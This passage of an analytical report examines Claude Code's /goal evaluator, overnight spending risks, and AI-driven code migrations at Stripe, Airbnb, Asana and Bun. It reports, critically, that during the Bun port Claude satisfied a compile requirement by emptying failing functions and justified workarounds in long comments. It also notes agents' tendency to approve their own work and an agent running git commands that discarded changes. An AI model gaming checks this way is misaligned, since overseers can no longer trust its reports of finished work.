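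VentureBeat presents Anthropic's separate evaluator as the better design. It quotes Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr, who calls the model doing the work "the worst judge of whether it's done". Brownell adds that the idea isn't new and works best where the end state is easy to verify. The article gives no figures for either command, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the separate evaluator prevents.

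The video-game experiment at Anthropic partly supports the idea. But its separate tester could use the running program, which the /goal evaluator can't do, and even so it was too lenient at first. The /goal evaluator is also usually a smaller model than the worker.

A separate judge therefore helps most when the worker gives up early or overlooks part of the condition. In the shop example, it caught an unfinished job, a partial test run and a change to a forbidden file, all of which were visible in the conversation. It adds much less when the condition is only an exit code, because the worker can check that just as well. To check quality, Osmani has one subagent write a change and another verify it, and stresses that the /goal evaluator doesn't do the second subagent's job. The evaluator checks only whether the conversation shows that the stated rules hold.

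The Codex work at Trail of Bits shows how much checking a company may add when mistakes have serious consequences. One engineer built a system that starts a separate Codex goal for each serious bug in the Rust programming language's records and looks for similar bugs. A first judge decides whether each candidate is a real security risk. A second, running on a different model, looks for proof that someone could exploit it. If both agree, a person checks for duplicates before reporting anything. Every Rust bug the company submitted in the project came through this system, so goals in which Codex judges its own work can produce useful results, but the company didn't rely on Codex's verdict to decide what to submit.

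Clear reports of the evaluator returning "met" when the condition was false are hard to find. Daily Dose of Data Science warns that the evaluator can "hallucinate" success on a vague goal but gives no real example. The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because users discover a false verdict only by checking the work, and many use /goal to avoid checking each step.

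### Runaway spending

Reports of runaway spending are easier to find, although the two clearest concern other commands. In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that, while they slept, Codex asked for permission to do something outside the original goal, got no answer, and kept sending four or five messages a minute from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. Those 1,440 to 1,800 messages used up the allowance on a $200 plan. Codex's /goal was still experimental at the time. If the messages involved no tool use, Claude Code's current safeguard would have ended a similar loop within several turns.

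The larger bill came from Claude Code's /loop, a command that repeats a prompt at intervals. In *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, u/procrastinator_eng describes setting it to check some code changes every 30 minutes and then forgetting about it. The loop ran 46 times in 26 hours on Opus 4.7. A long session left open for data analysis accounted for part of the $6,000, so the loop's share is unclear. Anthropic's usage page was several days behind and gave no warning. A completion condition might have ended the loop sooner, but the user's main mistake was leaving repeated work running without a limit.

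A turn limit doesn't firmly cap spending on a /goal run. Claude reports how many turns it has used, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached, so a miscount could let the run continue past it. Claude Code also resets its own turn count when a user resumes a session. And a turn can contain any number of commands, so twenty turns could include a thousand commands, each adding the cost of rereading the conversation.

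Codex lets users set a token budget for a goal. For Claude Code, *How to Cap a Claude Code Loop's Spend* by youcanbuildthings recommends `--max-budget-usd`, which stops a non-interactive run once it has spent a given amount. This is much safer than a turn limit for overnight work. The evaluator adds little to the bill, since reading 500,000 tokens for a verdict costs 5 cents at Haiku 5.5's lowest price.

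### Other ways to keep Claude working

The Claude Code team defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met" and treats /goal as one of several kinds. The team counts even an ordinary prompt as the start of a turn-based loop. A goal-based loop uses /goal, a time-based loop runs at intervals, and a proactive loop starts on a schedule or in response to an event, with no person present. The team sorts the four kinds by what the user hands over: first checking the work, then deciding when to stop, then deciding when to start, and finally writing the prompt.

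| Method | What starts the next round of work | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | The user | Claude judges the task complete |
| /goal | The end of a turn | The evaluator, certain errors or the user |
| Scripted Stop hook | The end of a turn | The user's script |
| /loop | A time interval | The user, Claude or the loop's expiry |
| Auto mode | Nothing; it only approves actions within a turn | Claude judges the task complete |
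| Workflow | The next planned stage | The last stage |

A scripted Stop hook is the closest alternative and removes the evaluator's main weakness. jakelin gives an example that runs the test suite each time Claude tries to stop. If the tests pass, the script lets the turn end. If they fail, it blocks the stop and sends Claude the test output. After ten failed attempts, it sends Claude an instruction to report a diagnosis instead of trying again. The script counts the attempts itself, so the limit doesn't depend on a model's reading of the conversation.

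When a single exit code can show whether the work is done, such a script is a better check than /goal. But it takes more effort to set up than a condition in plain English, and it stays in a settings file, so it also applies to later sessions. A plain-English condition can also include rules that are awkward to script. Neither method protects against bad tests, or against deleted tests unless the user forbids deleting them.

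Anthropic added /loop on 7 March 2026, two months before /goal. /loop suits work that depends on something outside the session, such as checking every five minutes whether a colleague has commented on a change. Osmani notes that recurring loops expire after seven days and stop when the user starts a new conversation. Since 6 November, a loop that sets its own pace also ends if Claude finishes a turn without scheduling another. Users can run /schedule to move jobs to the cloud if they must continue with the computer off.

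Auto mode works well with /goal. A goal doesn't change Claude Code's permissions, so in manual mode a run could wait all night for approval of a single command.

A workflow organises many subagents, sometimes hundreds, so Anthropic recommends trying one on a small part of the job first. A workflow can also run inside a goal. The team's example combines a workflow with /schedule, /goal and auto mode. Every hour, a scheduled run looks for bug reports in a feedback channel, and its goal is to deal with every report it finds. For each bug, a workflow tries three solutions in parallel and has another agent criticise them, while auto mode handles the permissions. The sample prompt has no turn limit, although the same article advises users to set one.

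## Stripe's migration in a 50-million-line codebase

Anthropic's launch announcement describes the Stripe migration in only two sentences. According to Anthropic, Stripe reported during early testing that Fable 5 had "compressed months of engineering into days". The example was a "codebase-wide migration" in 50 million lines of Ruby code, which the model "performed" in one day. A team working by hand would have needed more than two months.

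### What the 50 million lines refer to

Fifty million lines is the size of the codebase Fable 5 worked in. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those lines the model changed. Some retellings confuse the two, including one from a code-review company, Octopus' *Fable 5 Rewrites 50M Lines in a Day. Who Reviews It?*

Two months is too short for a team to rewrite all 50 million lines by hand. Another Stripe team had 10,000 lines to convert from Scala to Java. Claw Times, citing Anthropic's product page, reports an estimate of ten engineer-weeks by hand, or 200 lines per working day. With Claude Code, the team finished in four days. At the manual rate, one engineer would need about 1,000 years to rewrite 50 million lines, and a team of ten would need about 100 years.

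The same pace gives a rough idea of how much code the model may have changed. Five engineers would have 225 working days between them in nine weeks, enough to convert 45,000 lines, or 0.09% of the codebase. If they made only small edits taking ten minutes each, they could make about 10,800. Anthropic doesn't give the team size, and a bigger team or easier edits would raise these figures. But "codebase-wide" most likely means that the model made changes in many places and left most of the code unchanged.

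Other big migrations follow that pattern. In the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely describes how Uber moved 600,000 tests to a new version of the testing tool JUnit. The work spanned 15 million lines of code and changed 1.25 million of them, about 8%.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic doesn't say what kind of migration it was. A codebase-wide migration could mean renaming a function everywhere or switching to a library that works differently, which is much harder. The announcement also has no figures for lines changed, tests passed, mistakes found or money spent, and it doesn't mention whether engineers reviewed the result.

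It also isn't clear what the day includes. Someone had to choose the migration, write the instructions and give the model access to the code, which could have taken an hour or several weeks. "Performed" could mean that the new code was running in Stripe's live systems, or only that the model had finished writing it.

Newly written code can be far from ready to put into service. Anthropic recently moved its Messages API, which other programs use to reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that the company then had to find a way to verify the new version, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that its tests don't cover. Stripe handles other companies' payments, so it has at least as much reason to verify migrated code carefully.

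The announcement does not show that Stripe used /goal, or even Claude Code. Claw Times reports that Stripe gave Claude Code to all 1,370 of its engineers, but the company also has its own coding agents, called minions. According to Lenny's Newsletter, minions run on a different harness, Goose, and Stripe reviews 1,300 AI-written code changes a week. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* adds that minions follow plans in which fixed program steps alternate with decisions by the agent. If Stripe ran the migration with minions, it did not use /goal.

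Port also describes a firm rule that minions write code and humans merge it into the main codebase. If Stripe kept to this rule, at least one person approved the migration. But a person can approve a change to thousands of files without reading all of them, so the rule is little evidence of how closely anyone checked.

A search in early December 2026 found no account of this migration by Stripe itself, although its engineering blog covers several of its other large code changes in detail. Anthropic's *Customer stories* promotes Stripe but doesn't mention a migration. Agentic Up's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes a first-person quotation to Stripe, but the wording is so close to Anthropic's that it adds no detail. The same article gives the migration's duration as one day in some places and three days in others.

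Other accounts add details. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* changes "months of engineering" to five months. MindStudio, a company with a blog about AI agents, describes a system in which Fable 5 sorted files by difficulty, changed them, ran the relevant tests and logged failures for engineers to review. That would be a sensible approach, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe it, so MindStudio's account can't count as evidence of what Stripe did.

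### Searching and splitting the work

Stripe says its Ruby codebase has around 50 million lines. At an assumed ten tokens per line, that is 500 million tokens, or 500 full context windows. Reading all of it once would cost $5,000 at Fable 5's launch price. A different Stripe article, from April 2026, gives a figure of 42 million lines, which would lower the totals to 420 windows and $4,200. One number may be rounded, or the two may cover different files.

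A company that would otherwise pay a team for two months could easily afford $5,000. Anthropic says the port of Bun, a JavaScript tool with about 1% as much code as Stripe, used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens. That is nearly twelve times as many as one pass through Stripe's codebase would use. The context window is a harder limit than cost. Five hundred subagents could each read a different part of the codebase, but none of them would see how its part connected to the rest.

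Searching first makes more sense. Suppose Stripe wanted to replace an old function that formats amounts of money. An ordinary search program can find every line containing the function's name, and only the list of matches has to enter the model's context window. If there are 10,000 matches and each requires reading 100 lines of nearby code, the model reads a million lines, or 2% of the codebase. That is ten million tokens, which costs $100. Fifty subagents could take 200 matches each and read 200,000 tokens apiece.

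The model could also write a script to make the change wherever the code follows a common pattern, then handle the exceptions one by one. For a simple replacement, this would be faster and cheaper than having it edit every line. The work would also be easier to check, since an engineer could read one script instead of thousands of edits.

Searching is less reliable in Ruby because a program can build a function's name while it runs, so the full name might not appear anywhere in the code. Stripe's engineers faced a similar problem when working out which tests a change could affect. They record which files each test opens instead of trying to predict the affected tests from the code. When a file changes, the system reruns the tests that previously opened it.

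Stripe needs this system because it has about 100,000 Ruby test files, which would take four months to run one after another. Stripe spreads the tests over many machines and, on average, runs only about 5% of them for each change. A codebase-wide migration could trigger far more, and a change to code that every test loads would trigger them all. Four months is about 2,900 hours, so finishing a full run in one hour would need about 2,900 machines.

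Finishing a migration in a day therefore depends on the testing system as well as the model. If a company's full test suite took all night on one machine, Fable 5 could write the same edits just as fast but would get only one full test run that day. The test machines also cost money, separately from the tokens.

### Stripe's earlier large changes

Stripe had changed millions of lines at once before, without a language model. On a Saturday in 2024, two of its engineers reformatted a 25-million-line Ruby codebase. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes the program they used, rubyfmt, which changes the layout of code but not what it does. This made the result easier to check, because Stripe could compare each file's structure before and after formatting.

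The work leading up to that Saturday took much longer. Rubyfmt began as a personal project in 2018, and two Stripe engineers started working on it full time in 2022. Stripe first tried it on files whose owners had opted in. On the day, the engineers held back a small minority of files that rubyfmt couldn't yet handle.

Two years earlier, Stripe had converted 3.7 million lines of code from Flow to TypeScript, a similar system for declaring data types. Skill Recordings' *Migrating 3.7 Million Lines of Code to TypeScript with Tyler Krupicka* dates the switch to Sunday, 6 March 2022. Stripe made the switch in a single change, so hundreds of engineers found the code in TypeScript on Monday morning.

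Stripe's *Migrating millions of lines of code to TypeScript* describes about a year of preparation. The team adapted a conversion script from another company, Airtable, and spent months correcting it. In one kind of function, for example, the script removed parentheses that affected the meaning of the code. The first conversion of the main codebase left over 97,000 type errors, which the team marked to be ignored for the time being. By improving the script, it got the number down to 37,000, or one for every hundred lines. (Stripe's article says one per thousand, but that doesn't fit its own totals.)

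The tests missed some faults. In the last week, people testing the software by hand found that users in other languages would have lost their translations, because one piece of code still looked for files ending in ".js". The team fixed this before the switch and dealt with other problems over the following weeks.

Finishing a large code change in a day is therefore not unusual once the preparation is done. A language model could save the most time in the preparation. When the TypeScript script couldn't handle a case, an engineer had to work out and add a rule. A model can often read the unusual code and convert it directly, or write the new rule itself.

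So it matters what Stripe's day with Fable 5 included. If the model went from a short instruction to tested code in a day, it did the kind of work that took most of the TypeScript team's year, though probably on a smaller scale. But if engineers had already spent weeks on scripts and instructions, the day was more like the Saturday in 2024.

The earlier cases also make "by hand" a doubtful comparison. Stripe's engineers didn't convert 3.7 million lines by hand, and they might not have done this migration by hand either. By May 2026, Stripe also had a tool for upgrading its Java code automatically, in small changes that engineers could review. A team with a good script might have needed far less than two months.

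### The test migrations at Airbnb and Asana

Airbnb and Asana both used AI to replace Enzyme, a tool for testing parts of web pages, with React Testing Library. Enzyme tests directly check a component, such as a button, while React Testing Library tests check the page the user would see, so someone has to rewrite each test rather than just change a few names.

In March 2025, when the leading coding model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Airbnb described its migration of 3,500 test files. Gergely reports that Airbnb's engineers built a program that took each file through five phases and retried the ones that failed. This migrated 75% of the files in four hours. They then improved the program and ran it for another four days, which brought the total to 97%. They finished the rest themselves in a week, starting from the model's attempts. The whole project took six weeks, so about a month went to other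 work, presumably much of it building and improving the program.

Asana used OpenAI's Codex to migrate the last 3,000 or so of its 4,000 or more files. This took two calendar weeks and cost about $12,000 for the model and computing. OpenAI compared this with a previous plan of at least five years and roughly $6 million. But Asana had begun the migration in 2024, and had already moved about a quarter of the files, with some help from the language models of the time, and improved the way its tests set up their data.

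Dan Ubilla, who leads developer productivity at Asana, explained the estimates to Gergely. Asana expected the migration to take five years because it had low priority and engineers would work on it when they had time. OpenAI's comparison is therefore between two weeks of concentrated work and five years of occasional work.

### How companies estimate months of work by hand

To get the $6 million, Asana made a generous guess at how long an engineer needs to migrate and check one file. It multiplied this by the number of files left, added time for removing the old tool, and multiplied the total by an engineer's hourly rate. Gergely thinks the result is probably too high, because engineers get faster after the first few files.

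Airbnb's estimate for the same kind of work provides a rough check. In the table, an engineer-year is 2,000 hours and costs $300,000, the salary figure Gergely takes from OpenAI's calculation.

| Migration | Size | Estimate by hand | Implied pace by hand | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, tests | about 3,000 files | $6 million, or 20 engineer-years | 13 hours per file | 2 weeks |
| Airbnb, tests | 3,500 files | 1.5 engineer-years | 50 minutes per file | 6 weeks |
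| Stripe, Scala to Java | 10,000 lines | 10 engineer-weeks | 200 lines per day | 4 days |
| Stripe, Fable 5 | not given | over 2 months for a team | unknown | 1 day |

Asana estimated about fifteen times as much time per file as Airbnb did. Its tests may have been longer, and its total includes removing the old tool, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Such estimates can be badly wrong without anyone noticing, because once a model has done the job, no one repeats it by hand to check.

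If Stripe's estimate was too high by the same factor, the team would have needed about three working days instead of two months. An error that large is possible, but there is some evidence against it. Around 2021, Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines of JavaScript to TypeScript, with about ten engineers involved. That is an actual duration rather than an estimate, and it shows that even a modest migration can take a team far longer than two months.

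### Reasons for belief and doubt

Fable 5 could plausibly have done a repetitive migration in a day. Airbnb's program migrated more than 2,600 test files in four hours using early-2025 models, and those tests needed substantial rewriting. If Stripe's migration took about 10,000 small edits, a much stronger model with many subagents wouldn't have needed to work exceptionally fast to finish in a day.

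Stripe's codebase also suits this kind of work because it has both tests and Sorbet, a program that checks Ruby code for mismatched data types. Stripe's *Sorbet* reports that by 2017, before the program existed, engineers were scared to make sweeping changes. An agent can use Sorbet and the tests to find many of its own mistakes within minutes. Because Anthropic named Stripe, the company could have objected publicly if the figures were wrong.

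However, Anthropic chose this example to launch a product. It doesn't say how many migrations Stripe tried, whether others failed, or how Opus 4.8 would have done on the same job. Without a comparison to Opus 4.8, readers can't tell how much of the speed came from Fable 5 and how much came from Stripe's tests or from the task being one that an older model could also have handled.

The biggest gap concerns what Stripe's engineers did. Gergely observes that engineers at Airbnb, Asana and Uber had to plan their migrations, design the checks and stay involved throughout. Stripe's engineers may have done the same, or they may have given Fable 5 a goal and returned a day later to a finished migration. Anthropic's two sentences are consistent with both, but only the second possibility would support the Claude Code team's claim about setting goals.

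## Two language ports at Anthropic: Bun and an internal Python tool

Anthropic has published far more about two migrations by its own staff than about Stripe's. Both were ports, meaning they moved code from one programming language to another. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript over a weekend.

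Bun's code is public, so outsiders could inspect the result. This matters because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner and sells the model he used, which gave it a commercial reason to want an impressive port. It also had a practical reason to want the port to work, because Claude Code runs on Bun.

### Why Sumner left Zig

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs code packages and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports over 22 million downloads a month and 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments. Many of Bun's bugs came from memory management. A program has to release, or "free", the memory it reserves, and in Zig the programmer writes the instruction to do this. If that instruction is missing, the program leaks memory, using more and more of it. Freeing the same memory twice can crash the program. Bun is especially prone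 to these mistakes because JavaScript frees memory automatically and Bun's own code doesn't, so the two systems have to be kept consistent about which memory is still in use.

Anthropic illustrates the difference between the languages with a function that reads a configuration file into memory and hands the text to whatever code called it. In Zig, the calling code needs two lines:

```zig
const text = try readConfig(allocator);
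defer allocator.free(text);
```

The second line frees the memory when the surrounding block of code ends. If the programmer forgets it, Zig's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, accepts the code anyway. The leak shows up only in use. In Rust, one line is enough:

```rust
let text = read_config();
```

Here `text` owns the memory, and Rust frees it automatically at the end of the block. If the code moves `text` to another owner and then uses it again, the compiler rejects the program. This helps an agent because a compiler error shows the faulty line, while a slow leak might go unnoticed for weeks.

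Rust's protection doesn't fully cover code in blocks marked `unsafe`, which can do things the compiler can't check, such as use memory that belongs to a C or C++ library. Bun depends on several of these libraries, including Safari's JavaScript engine, so it will always need some unsafe code.

Sumner had planned to keep Zig and add stricter rules, because a rewrite would take a small team a year, during which users would get no fixes. Then he gave himself a week to see whether Anthropic's unreleased model could do it. heise's *AI Porting* quotes a comment he made on 5 May that there was "a very high chance" he would throw all the code out, but he merged it nine days later.

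He decided to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the Zig code, leaving improvements for later. The result was awkward Rust, but the agents could compare each new file with its original, and Bun's programmers could still navigate the code.

### The rulebook and the list of gaps

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a rulebook. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes it as a 600-line file. The rulebook bans Rust's standard functions for files and networks, because Bun has its own. Where Rust's ownership rules make a literal translation impossible, an agent may rearrange the code but has to leave a note for later readers. According to Anthropic, eight subagents then searched the rulebook for eight kinds of common failure, which Sumner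 chose from experience.

The rulebook covered code with a direct equivalent in Rust. Its biggest gap was memory lifetimes, meaning how long each piece of memory has to last. Zig code often leaves this information unstated, but Rust requires it. Sumner had a workflow examine every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime. Two reviewing agents criticised each proposal, and the results went into a table.

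*How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis compiled with five AI research agents, is the fullest outside account of that table. It counts 2,253 rows, each with evidence for the choice. The translation workflow told each translating agent to look up the rows for its file, so dozens of agents didn't have to make the same decisions separately and perhaps differently.

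In its guide to such projects, Anthropic adds a dependency map at this stage to show which files rely on which others, so that agents can translate related files together. Sumner had tried to untangle Bun's dependencies just before starting his own port, but he hadn't gone far enough and had to return to them after the translation.

### The trial on three files

Sumner tested the agents on three files before using them on 1,448. In his account, one agent translated each file, two checked the translation against the original and the rulebook, and a fourth applied their corrections.

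Anthropic describes a different trial, which may have been a separate round. One agent translated three files following the rulebook, another translated them "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole codebase. Anthropic recommends throwing the trial files away, because their purpose is to improve the rules.

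### Translation and adversarial review

The full translation went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and one ran a Git command that sets aside unfinished changes. Another restored changes, and then one ran a command that discards them. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid these commands and Rust's compiler, which was too slow to run after every file. He then settled on four copies of the project with 16 agents in each, because a separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk.

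The 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. Each file went through the same four roles as in the trial. If an agent couldn't translate a passage with confidence, it marked it for later. A script assigned work by checking which Rust files already existed on disk, so the run could resume after an interruption. At the end of this stage, none of the code worked yet.

Sumner calls the checking "adversarial review". A subagent reviews the changed code without seeing the writer's reasoning, and is told to assume the code is wrong. This is meant to counter agents' tendency to approve their own work.

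Sumner gives an example from the code that starts other programs. Bun called a C library to close a connection, which the library does a moment later. Rust, by default, freed the connection's memory as soon as the block ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but the reviewer caught the bug, and the fix was to stop Rust from freeing that memory. An ordinary test might have missed the bug, because its effects depend on what else is in memory at the time.

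### Changing the process that produced the code

When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the files. Anthropic presents this as the main lesson of both ports. If a reviewer keeps finding the same error, someone adds a sentence to the rulebook and has the agents regenerate the affected files.

The main reason for this approach is the number of files, 1,448. Correcting an error in one file leaves the same error in the next fifty, and regenerating the file later would erase the correction. Fixing a rule uses tokens but takes little human time. Agents still edited the code directly, patching thousands of individual errors, and Sumner looked for patterns in those errors.

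In the clearest case, Sumner asked for all parts of the program to compile, and Claude responded by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones. The request had the same weakness as a careless completion condition, since empty functions compile. Claude also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours Claude had stopped both emptying functions and writing the long comments.

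This supervision took up most of the 11 days. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, read their output, and had Claude change them when something looked wrong. He doesn't mention /goal, which Anthropic released three days before he merged the code.

### Compiler errors as a list of jobs

Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, and Bun's code had many. One workflow determined where the code involved should go, and another moved it.

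That exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The workflow ran the compiler's checks for a crate once, saved the errors to a file and divided them among the agents, again with two reviewers and a fixer. Each remaining error was a task, so nobody had to decide what to do next. Gergely reports that the agents worked through the errors from midnight to 11:30 a.m., and that Sumner and the team slept for part of that time.

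The code compiled, but Bun then crashed on startup. Another workflow tried Bun's commands one by one, recorded each crash and assigned agents to fix them. Once Bun could run a single test file, the agents could start on the test suite.

### The test suite as referee

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without translation. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Few companies have a suite like this. Many have tests in the same language as the program, and those tests can depend on internal functions that disappear in a port. For those projects, Anthropic recommends rewriting the tests to check the program from outside, without relying on its internal functions. The new tests should pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken version.

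The agents ran about 100 test files at a time and fixed the failures. Some of Bun's tests open as many network connections as the machine allows or start 10,000 processes, so Sumner limited the memory and processing power the tests could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. According to Anthropic, only one process could rebuild the program. That process collected the agents' fixes, rebuilt once and reran the affected tests.

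The last stage used Bun's continuous integration system, which builds and tests the code on six combinations of operating system and processor. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and then on the remaining platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the code on 14 May.

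Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but michaellady found that some tests changed in the last 48 hours. At least one change has a good explanation. A test expected Bun to give an error when data contained 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version needs less memory per level and read the data successfully. Still, tests are a weaker check on a new program when the same project can change them to fit it.

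A more serious limit is that tests check only the behaviour someone thought to test, so passing them would not have been enough. During the port, agents looked for places where Rust's compiler might optimise the code wrongly. Rust normally guarantees that nothing else will change a value while a function has exclusive access to it, so the compiler may keep using an earlier copy. In Bun, JavaScript could sometimes change the value in the meantime. The agents started with 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 of them as real faults by reading the machine code. According to michaellady, the team fixed 22 before the merge and missed one.

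### The 19 regressions

By 8 July, when Sumner published his article, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Zig's `assert`, for instance, is an ordinary function that checks whether something is true, so any code inside the check always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the finished version of a program, along with any code inside it. One of these checks in Bun also carried out a step needed to update a web page while a developer edits it. The step ran in test builds but was missing from the version for users, which broke updates in some projects. The Rust line matched the Zig line so closely that a reviewer comparing them could easily have approved it.

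Another regression came from a temporary number. An agent had written 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, with a note to put in the proper value later, but the 64 stayed in the code. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could keep from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A third, almost harmless mistake made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

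Nineteen regressions are few for a change of this size, but the count was taken early, when the first stable Rust release was still six weeks away and most users had the Zig version. Sumner also counts 128 older bugs that the Rust version fixes.

### Memory, size and speed

The often-quoted figure of a million lines refers to the merged change, which added 1,009,272 lines. Bun itself had about 780,000 lines of Rust by July.

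The biggest improvement was in memory use. In a test that built the same small project 2,000 times, the Zig version leaked about 3 MB per build and ended at 6,745 MB. The Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. Rust's automatic freeing of memory explains some of the difference, since the team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but hadn't trusted the fix enough to merge it.

The speed gains were small. Web servers handled 3% to 5% more requests, and a typical build of a website took 13.0 seconds instead of 13.6.

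Bun's program file shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows in July, but part of that reduction was gone by the August release. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August file was up to 17% smaller. On the most common type of PC processor, it was 13% smaller on Linux and 10% smaller on Windows. On Macs, it was slightly larger than before.

Sumner estimated that about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks in July. Of those blocks, 78% were a single line, typically a call into a C library or a pointer that came from C++.

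### What the port cost

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic repeats the figure but lists only 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, which come to $93,500 at Fable 5's launch rates. Sumner's article also lists 72 billion tokens read from the cache, which are text the harness resends at each step. At about $1 per million tokens, these cached reads account for the difference.

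| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| Cache reads | 72 billion | about $1 | about $72,000 |
| Total | | | about $165,500 |

Rereading old text therefore cost more than reading new text or writing. At ten tokens a line, the million lines would need ten million output tokens, about one seventieth of what the agents produced. The rest went into thinking, reviews, corrections and discarded code.

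The same tokens would cost about $89,000 on Fable 5.2 and $52,000 on Opus 5.5, mainly because cache reads are now much cheaper. These figures are rough because those models might need more or fewer tokens for the job.

Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for "much of" the work. Anthropic says that both he and Krieger used Fable for key steps and combined several classes of model, but neither Sumner nor Anthropic says which model did which steps. The total cost matches Fable's prices almost exactly, so Sumner probably priced every token at Fable's rates. If cheaper models did part of the work, the real list price was lower.

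Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At the $300,000 per engineer-year that OpenAI used for Asana, that would cost $900,000, more than five times the $165,000 token bill. The bill covers only tokens used before the merge, so it leaves out Sumner's time, the test machines and the months of work between the merge and the release. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, called $165,000 "an incredible deal" in a comment that Gergely quotes. He added that Fable worked best on focused tasks with a clear measure of success, which describes this port well.

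### Criticism from outside engineers

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied to Sumner the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He admits he had doubted that the technology could do this, and says Sumner succeeded. Kelley isn't neutral, since Bun had donated $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation and stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. His technical objections are still worth taking seriously.

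Kelley asks why a test suite that let so many bugs through in Zig should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust. The 19 regressions support this objection, because they all got past the tests. The objection is weaker for memory bugs, because Rust's compiler catches many of them without a test.

Whether the code was reviewed depends on what counts as a review. Two instances of Claude checked each file, and Sumner compared much of the Rust with the Zig himself. But michaellady found no approval by a human reviewer, and nobody could have read everything before the merge, since that would have meant reading about 190 lines a minute for eleven eight-hour days. The team also deleted the rulebook, the lifetime table and its lists of known faults from the project just before merging. Reviewers could still recover them from the project's history, but the main version no longer showed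 which faults the agents had found or whether anyone had fixed them.

Kelley also argues that Bun could have become smaller and faster without leaving Zig. The speed gain came from cross-language optimisation, which Zig already supported. Sumner's article partly confirms the point about size. The port itself saved between 3.8 and 6.8 MB, largely because the old code had overused one of Zig's features, and the team found the remaining savings by other means. According to the 1.4 release, some of its memory savings also came from changes in how Bun allocates memory. These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence that Bun needed Rust.

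Kelley also points out that Sumner didn't give compile times. Zig's own compiler, at about 600,000 lines, builds from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuilds after an edit in 90 milliseconds. Slow compilation delays a team of agents, and it is why Sumner had to keep them from running the compiler during the translation.

### The dispute over unsafe code

Two days after the merge, news spread on Hacker News that Bun's Rust code had failed a standard memory check. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), one function that Bun presented as safe could leave the program with a reference to memory that no longer existed. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns programmers but doesn't make the function safer.

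Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, found 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that the team could replace about 9,300 of them and listed more functions that Bun wrongly presented as safe. In July, Bun still had about 13,000 unsafe blocks.

A commenter in the discussion *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged* argued that the word "unsafe" merely labels risks the original code already had, and that unsafe Rust throughout is easier to analyse than a mixture of two languages. That is a good defence of an intermediate stage, but it doesn't fully cover the wrongly labelled functions, because programmers rely on those labels to decide where to look for faults. The 4% figure can't measure the remaining risk, both because of the wrong labels and because a mistake in one unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses.

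The team kept looking for such faults after the merge. An early security review found 36 problems that an attacker might reach, though michaellady doesn't say how many were already in the Zig version. The team dropped three of the automatic fixes, including one that would have introduced a new memory fault and another that didn't close the hole it targeted. Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review by July, and constant testing with random input, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

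### How the Rust version has fared

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, about a month after the merge. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer for evidence of the switch and found the names of 563 Rust files. A serious fault would have affected a very large number of developers, so the fact that few people noticed the switch is some of the best evidence that the port worked.

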